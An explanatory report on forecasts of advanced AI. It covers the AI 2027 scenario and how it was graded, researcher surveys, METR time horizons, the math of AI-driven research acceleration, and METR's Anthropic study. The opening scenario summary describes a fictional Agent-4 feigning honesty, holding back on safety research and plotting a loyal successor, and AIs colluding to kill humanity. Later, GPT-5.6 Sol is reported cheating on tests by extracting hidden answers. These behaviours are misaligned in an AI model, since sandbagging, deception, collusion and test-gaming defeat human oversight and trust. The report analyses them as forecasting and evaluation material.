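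| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than anyone at AI research | 50 times |

The March figure allows for the kind of bottleneck Narayanan stresses. OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the world's best coders working at 30 times human speed, but the pace of progress only quadruples, because research involves more than coding.

China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026 and steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain in February 2027. By autumn DeepCent, China's leading AI company, is two months behind OpenBrain. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and, where nobody could check its honesty, for seeming honest. It cares about research success, treats its rules as an annoyance and plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. Agent-3, which still monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been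 holding back. When OpenBrain's safety researchers learn of this and other warning signs, they write a memo, and somebody leaks it to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has a different ending for each choice.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. American and Chinese AIs then run an arms race and settle it in 2029 by designing a joint successor that is secretly loyal to them rather than to people. In mid-2030, once robots can keep the economy going, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

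In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing their thoughts, questions them separately and catches them contradicting one another. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker system that reasons in readable English. The president gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computers, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. An apparently aligned superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and makes a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart. By 2030 a bloodless coup has led to elections in China, and countries are joining a world government that America plainly controls.

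Both endings have AGI in 2027, superintelligence within about a year of automated coding, and power concentrated in one place. In the race ending, two AIs merge by agreement, much like the bargain that *Paths to singleton* describes, and no person controls the result. In the slowdown ending, between ten and twenty executives and officials control the strongest AI. These endings are two of the eight futures set out at the start of the report, and of the report's three questions, they differ only on control.

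### The most likely year and the median

The title caused a lasting misunderstanding. When the scenario was published, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

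*Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten the same day as the scenario, reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028 while the team was writing, and that other members' medians ran into the early 2030s. Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, had rewritten the team's drafts to make them more engaging. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website saying that 2027 had not been its median. According to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki, several newspapers had compared the year the team originally considered most likely with its newer medians, which made the change in its forecasts look bigger than it was.

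### How the authors graded themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. Across all the quantitative measures, they estimated that real progress ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At 50%, the real world would take a year to reach a level that the scenario reaches in six months. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

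| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025, 81% by the end of the year |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the first method, which gives the less flattering result. The length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the team's central model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had originally published, which contained an error. A forecaster who chooses between the two curves afterwards can judge the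 forecast more generously.

A July revision with more data put the overall figure at about 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. But the August grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including SWE-bench, which was one of the worst misses, so some of the improvement since February may come from that omission.

The update called the story's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. It judged the next section, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, because there was no sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects. The largest numerical error concerned how much the public cares about AI. The update suggested that the survey used to measure this may have been a poor choice, which may be true, but forecasters often explain their misses this way. AI 2027 also gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months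 over its American rivals, but the AI Futures Project later put the real lead at zero to two months.

The authors use the grade to adjust their dates. In the scenario, the takeoff runs from 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 to 49 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that reality is following the same path more slowly. Individual measures can also change quickly. In August, they ranked AI's contribution to the speed of AI research among the measures furthest behind. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put it five months ahead, provided that an estimate by METR was right.

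### What others found

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, put progress about a month behind the scenario and called the mid-2025 predictions substantially vindicated. That was generous, because the August predictions looked only four months ahead, so a month's delay meant progress at about 80% of the predicted pace. The SWE-bench score was also still below the predicted level at the end of the year.

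In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker*, kept by a consultant in Hamburg with no link to the authors, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The 27 make up 51% of all the predictions, or 87% of the 31 with a clear result. The consultant noticed that risks were arriving before the capabilities meant to produce them. Most of the capability predictions were running late, but in spring 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws. In the scenario, an AI does not become nearly as good as the best human hackers until early 2027.

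FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* is less independent because its forecasters contributed to the original timeline work, though they had been the most cautious of the contributors. They had found the story far-fetched, and a year later they moved their own date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. They also admitted that a story is hard to score. For example, in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the Pentagon tried to blacklist a whole company, Anthropic, after it refused certain military terms, and a judge blocked the move. FutureSearch saw the same political logic in both, but a stricter scorer could count the prediction as wrong.

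By December, *MIT Technology Review* had found the scenario largely right about revenue, power use, data-centre spending, coding and hacking, but much weaker on how society would react, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Most other forecasters had erred in the opposite direction, by expecting too little progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that this was true of superforecasters, AI researchers and the public over the previous 18 months.

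This is a good record for such a specific story, but it mostly covers the part that was easier to predict. Up to the end of 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues were largely extending existing trends. They warned that their uncertainty grows sharply after that, and that the leap in 2027 could plausibly go five times faster or slower. Accurate revenue forecasts provide very little evidence about whether an AI will secretly work against its makers.

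### Improbable chains and vivid stories

Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, called *AI 2027* "Big Tech fan fiction", and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". Such remarks reflect how unlikely a long scenario is to happen in full. Even if each of ten steps has a 90% chance, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, and some are much less likely than 90%. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals that the AI develops a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. The team named them anyway because it wanted to commit to something.

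The exact story is very unlikely once the probabilities of its steps are multiplied, but its ending is more likely than the exact story because it could happen without many of those steps. Suppose China has a 40% chance of stealing the model, and America then races on in 70% of cases. The chance of a theft followed by a race, as in the story, is 28%. But if America would also race on in half of the cases without a theft, the total chance of a race is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 58%.

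A fair critic would therefore multiply only the probabilities of the steps the ending requires. AI must automate AI research, and this must speed up progress enormously. Training must give the AI harmful goals, people must fail to stop it in time, and the AI must be able to defeat them. The ending has about a 33% chance if each of these five steps has an 80% chance, but only about 3% if each has a 50% chance, so someone can find every step quite plausible and still think the ending very unlikely.

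Detail also makes a story easier to believe. Many readers will find "China steals an American model, and America races ahead" more convincing than "America races ahead", though the longer version can't be more probable. The team was counting on some of this effect, and Lifland said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That helps when people are ignoring a real danger, but it would make an imaginary danger feel just as real. The team added the hopeful ending partly so that readers wouldn't think it too sure of disaster. But both endings include the same intelligence explosion in 2027, so the hopeful one doesn't remind readers that progress might be slow.

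The AI 2027 team defends the scenario's detail mainly on the grounds that vague claims are hard to prove wrong. When claims are specific, people can see years later who was right, and critics have to say which step fails. The team offered prizes for rival scenarios. When a sceptic published *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a member of the team replied that most of the predictions seemed right in the median case and listed the exceptions, so the two sides disagreed much less than their titles suggest. Both accepted that at the end of 2027 AI would still be unable to make important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. AI has since solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, so both were too cautious.

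### When a forecast changes the race

A forecast can help bring about what it describes, as Sarma and colleagues noted of Moore's law. An American official who reads that China will steal the best model has a reason to distrust any treaty, and a Chinese official who reads that America will refuse a treaty and press its advantage has a reason to start racing first. Each would then see the other's behaviour as proof that the scenario was right.

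In a footnote, the AI Futures Project denies that it is hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy and says it hopes the events don't happen. The story could still have that effect, depending on who reads it and what they do next. The clearest sign would be the Chinese mobilisation it describes, but by August 2026 the group had seen no evidence of this. A forecast can also defeat itself. If OpenBrain's real counterparts tighten security because of the story and no theft takes place, graders will record a miss even though the warning worked. The group's later scenario, *AI 2040*, avoids some of this confusion because the group presents it openly as a recommendation.

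### What one story can test

A detailed scenario is useful for testing a schedule. Suppose an AI company plans to protect its models against foreign spies by the end of 2027. In *AI 2027*, spies steal a model that February, so the defences would be ten months late, and the company can ask which of them it could finish sooner. The British scenarios describe the world in 2030 and give much less detail about the order of events.

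By writing a scenario out in full, writers can also discover that they don't know how an outcome they hope for would come about. Lifland's team tried to write an ending in which the world slows down for long enough to be confident of making AI safe, but couldn't find political events leading to it that seemed realistic. In the ending they published, a pause of a few months is enough, which they regard as luck.

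But a single story can't show whether a plan depends on the story's assumptions. The company's security plan might look different if progress slowed, or if open-weight models were nearly as good as its own, leaving little worth stealing. Further stories can vary one assumption at a time. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), for example, gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. Each variation requires another long story, whereas CFG's nine yes-or-no questions cover 512 combinations but don't describe any of them month by month.

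## What forecasts say about when advanced AI will arrive

The dates in *AI 2027* rest mostly on one team's judgement. Other forecasters have polled thousands of researchers, assembled panels and extrapolated trends. Their central dates for AI that can do most or all human work range from the late 2020s into the next century, and much of that range comes from differences in the questions they ask.

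### Surveys, panels and company leaders

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, was 2116. This was still the latest large survey of AI researchers in early 2026, but its respondents had not yet seen an AI agent do a day's worth of programming.

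The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, made in April and May 2026. They came from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with strong records on short-term questions). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast for AGI's arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

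Both dates assume that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The panellists' median estimate of the chance of this was 80%. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2050, which implies an overall chance of only about 40%. The conditional chance rose to 75% by 2065, which implies about 60% overall, so the overall chance would pass 50% around 2057.

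On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, the combined forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. The site needs clear rules for deciding when a prediction has come true, and its rules for AGI are easier to meet than most definitions, which probably makes the forecast date earlier.

Some company leaders expect powerful AI much sooner. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that within one to two years, models would perform like Nobel laureates across several fields. But LeCun, while still at Meta, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and could take much longer.

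| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if most of the panel agree by 2100 that it exists |
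| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI under the site's own rules | About 2033 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI performs like a Nobel laureate in several fields | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI | November 2027, if progress is as fast as technically feasible |

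### How wording moves the answer

The survey's two dates are 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know what causes it. Different people answered the two questions. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

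Sarma and colleagues say the later date includes the time needed to deploy AI in the economy. But both questions told people to consider only what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Some respondents may have ignored that instruction, so the gap between the dates is weak evidence that researchers expect decades to pass between inventing such machines and using them.

Even the format of the question affects the forecast. Half of the researchers saw a list of years and gave a probability for each, while the other half saw a list of probabilities and gave a year for each. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group gave a 50% chance within 34 years (about 2057) and the second within 17 years (about 2040). The published date of 2047 averages the two forecasts.

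The 2026 panel's milestone leaves out physical work, which ought to make it easier to reach than the survey's. Yet the panel's experts gave a date three years later than the survey's, despite two and a half years of rapid progress in between. Changing the people and the question evidently affected the date more than that progress did. Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. Researchers' date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

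### From computing power to the length of tasks

Around 2020, the most influential forecasts came from models of computing power. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation would match the human brain and when developers could afford it. Its median date was about 2050. When analysts later updated its figures for computing and algorithms, they got about 2030. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, but its results also depended heavily on numbers that nobody had measured.

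Forecasters now rely more on what AI can do, especially its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is measured. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

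An agent's 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

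The extrapolation is simple. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, and the number of doublings between the two is

log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8.

The horizon would reach a month of work in about 15 months (May 2027) if it doubles every four months, or in about 27 months (May 2028) if it doubles every seven. Past data support a wide range of doubling times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. With an 89-day doubling time, the horizon would reach a month of work by January 2027.

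By spring 2026 the test's tasks were too short to measure the best models well. METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's current measurements, which use longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

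That allows a rough check on the extrapolation. Starting from 12 hours in February, a four-month doubling time gives 57 hours by November and a seven-month doubling time gives 29. A 40-hour week falls between them, though METR had since changed the tasks. A month of work is another 2.1 doublings beyond 40 hours, which AI would reach in about July 2027 at the current four-month pace, or in early 2028 at a seven-month pace.

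### Why a month-long horizon need not mean AGI

Employers would rarely accept a worker who fails half the time. In April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success, the longest horizon at 80% success was only 1.5 hours.

The original tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The people who set the human times knew little about the project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers rather than experienced staff. Agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks whether it passes.

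METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. If AI's time horizon for some kind of office work were a hundredth of its horizon for coding, that work would trail coding by 6.6 doublings, which is more than two years at a four-month doubling time and almost four years at seven months. AGI has to do most economically valuable work, so its arrival date depends on many such fields.

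Work that requires judgement may lag further. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests for AI as part of METR's November update, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

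Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The lowest and highest figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR didn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

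*How to Game the METR Plot* criticizes the earlier test more broadly. It counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Many were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises of the kind that companies deliberately train their models to do, for good commercial reasons, so progress on these tasks may overstate progress elsewhere.

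### Forecasts that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project uses time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. As *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Their medians for the Automated Coder show the second movement:

| Forecaster | December 2025 | Spring 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
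| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the spring change. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four because new models had kept up the fast growth seen since 2024. Impressed by Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This second change is a judgement about what the milestone requires, and at a four-month doubling time it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

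To rely less on such guesses, the group added a method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* based on how many times faster AI makes programmers. They assume that the gain, defined as this speed-up minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028.

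The result depends heavily on the starting speed-up. METR's trial suggested a value of at most 1.2, though METR thought this was too low. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, starting at 1.2 puts the milestone 33 months away, and starting at 4 puts it 13 months away. The group found it encouraging that this method, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent teams.

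The medians also don't show how much the forecasters differ in confidence. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. Brendan Halstead, a third member of the group, had a median of January 2029 and reached 90% in 2050. All three forecasters assume companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a regulation or agreed pause could delay the milestone without proving their forecasts wrong.

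Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible. Revisions in both directions are more reassuring than revisions that always go one way, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next change should make it now. But Kokotajlo's date moved by about two years in eight months, and a planner who had treated it as fixed would have lost half the preparation time they expected. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several forecasters moved their dates earlier again in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

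### Disagreement that definitions don't remove

Experts can differ widely even about a milestone that everyone understands. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

The main dispute about AGI is whether developers can reach it by enlarging and gradually improving today's kind of model. Those who think they can point out that performance has improved predictably as computing power and data have grown by several orders of magnitude. They mostly expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Others think AGI will require some new ideas, such as better ways to combine neural networks with logical reasoning, and expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s.

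A third group thinks current methods have limits that only a different approach can overcome, and that developing one could take until the 2050s or later. LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and can't plan. High-quality human text for training may also run out between 2026 and 2032, though developers can generate artificial data. Some sceptics add that current AI couldn't invent the new approach, in which case automating AI research wouldn't overcome these limits.

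Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. Forecasters who agree about what AI has achieved in mathematics can therefore still disagree about whether it will soon run a hospital or choose a promising research project.

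### How reliable the dates are

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be checked yet, but some shorter-term forecasts can, and they show that experts have often underestimated AI progress on tasks with checkable answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the panel's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey had finished.

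These misses are a reason to suspect that the experts' AGI dates are also too late. The evidence is limited, because a forecaster can underestimate progress in coding and still be right that other work will take decades. A good short-term record doesn't show that a forecaster's AGI date is right either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in that exercise was about right on test scores but too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

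Forecasters may also tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. An analysis of old predictions found this pattern, though Sarma and colleagues treat the analysis cautiously because it used little data. The survey's date of 2047, given in 2023, and the experts' date of 2050, given in 2026, both fit this pattern, since each was 24 years away. That could be a coincidence, because the 2016 survey's date was 45 years away.

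The tests that forecasters use to extrapolate AI progress quickly become too easy for the best models. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, close to the level of human experts. After that, the leading models' scores clustered near the maximum. Some high scores may also reflect memorization. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the questions in training.

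Many of the people who supply the evidence also have a stake in it. OpenAI paid for the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when the company announced its score. Meta entered a specially tuned model in a public ranking and released a different one. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Company leaders see unreleased models, so their forecasts contain information that outsiders lack, but forecasting imminent AGI also helps them attract investors and staff. Heavy investment doesn't independently confirm their forecasts, because the biggest spenders are often the companies making the boldest predictions.

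### What would narrow the range

Better questions would help and would take little extra effort. Surveyors could ask the same people about the same precisely defined milestone every year, use both formats, and report an overall probability as well as a date that assumes AGI will arrive. Readers could then see how much of a change in the forecasts came from new evidence.

Better measurement would cost more money. Sarma and colleagues want organisations independent of the AI companies to keep renewing their tests and to keep some of them secret, so that developers can't train models on the answers. Tests of messy work, graded by experienced people, would be especially useful because optimists and sceptics most clearly expect different results on them. Company records of how much AI research is already done by AI would help too, but most are private.

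At the current pace, AI will be able to do a month-long software task by about July 2027. If models by then also meet Epoch's standard for its own employees and design tests that METR's staff want to use, dates in the 2040s will be much harder to defend. If they still fail at both, the time horizon will look more like a measure of progress in software than of progress toward AGI.

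## How fast AI could speed up its own development

A time horizon that doubles every four months is growing exponentially at a steady rate. If AI does a growing share of the research behind the next AI, the doublings could speed up, as Good argued in 1965. They could also slow down, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A short calculation shows what determines which happens.

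### The feedback model

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. "Software" here means everything that determines how much useful AI work those chips can do, including training methods, model designs and data. If software becomes twice as efficient, the AI can do twice as much research per month on the same chips.

Let r be the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far). Suppose the field has done 100 years of researchers' work and r is 2. One software doubling then needs half a doubling of effort, which raises the total from 100 to about 141 years and so takes 41 more years of work. The next doubling raises the total from 141 to 200, which takes another 59 years of work. But the AI now works twice as fast, so it finishes those 59 years of work in the time 29 would have taken before. The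 second doubling therefore takes about 71% as long as the first.

In general, each software doubling multiplies the work needed for the next one by 2^(1/r) and the speed of the work by 2. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next four go like this:

| Software doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
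| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 | 6 | 8.1 |
| Third | 3.0 | 6 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 6 | 19.7 |
| All five | 17 months | 30 months | 59 months |

With r = 2, ten doublings, enough to make software about 1,000 times as good, would take just under 20 months. In theory, an endless series of doublings would take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707) ≈ 20 months, but software can't improve without limit, so some assumption must fail before then. With r = 0.7, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, and ten would take nearly 27 years.

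Researchers call it a software-only singularity if the feedback keeps accelerating for a long time on fixed hardware. Besides his 2023 takeoff model, Tom Davidson has a simpler model of this case. Lifland and colleagues report that it predicts superintelligence in around a year if one happens. Because the prediction assumes a software-only singularity, it leaves out most of the uncertainty about r.

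The obvious way to estimate r is from past progress. If cumulative effort doubled every two years while software doubled every year, r would be 2. But some of the past progress came from the additional computing that companies bought for experiments. An estimate that credits all of it to researchers' work will be too high for a future with fixed hardware. r could also change over time, since researchers may use up the easiest ideas first. Nobody outside the companies has the records needed to settle the matter.

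A recent speed-up doesn't show whether r is above or below 1 either. While AI takes over work from people, research gets faster whatever r is, because the total workforce is growing quickly. Whether r is above or below 1 matters only later, when AI does nearly everything and further growth has to come from better software.

### Experiments, hardware and judgement

The calculation assumes that doubling the AI workforce doubles the pace of research. But researchers also need to run experiments, which use the same chips as the AI workforce. A common simplification is that research output grows with the square root of labour and the square root of computing for experiments. Doubling the labour alone then raises output only 1.41 times, and each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. Under this rule, r = 2 no longer produces an explosion, because every doubling takes six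 months. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 90% longer than the one before.

This may be too pessimistic. Better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need, and if it halved the amount needed for every experiment, the original formula would apply again. Whether the estimate is too pessimistic depends on how much researchers can learn from small tests. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a full-sized test still occupies a large part of the company's computers.

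Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. So large gains don't require much larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, as one would expect if experiments are the main constraint.

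The fixed stock of chips in the model is a simplification, because companies keep buying more. But new hardware would loosen the constraint slowly, and an intelligence explosion that lasted a few months would end before anyone could build a chip factory.

How much AI speeds up research also depends on its judgement, or "taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. An AI that runs ten times as many experiments as a person, each a tenth as likely to teach anyone something, doesn't make research faster. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague aims into measures that an AI can't cheat on, and that people who expect AI to automate research overlook this. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text and how long an AI takes to master a video game it has never seen.

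Wu also pointed out that somebody has to supply the data. Patel paid for a study that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. This doesn't necessarily support Wu, because the data had improved mostly because people filtered it better and generated more artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field. If so, AI that can do their jobs can improve the data too. The study covers the first stage of training, so it is weaker evidence about the tasks and graders that developers use for reinforcement learning, where cheating is a bigger problem.

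### What METR found at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR look for signs of this feedback inside the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's AI. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

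The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the faster rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two years at the earlier rate.

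The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models might be too low, or that the company's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the team concluded, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

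METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

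Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster, which is a reasonable worry. But the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to estimate r. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding that readers have to take on trust.

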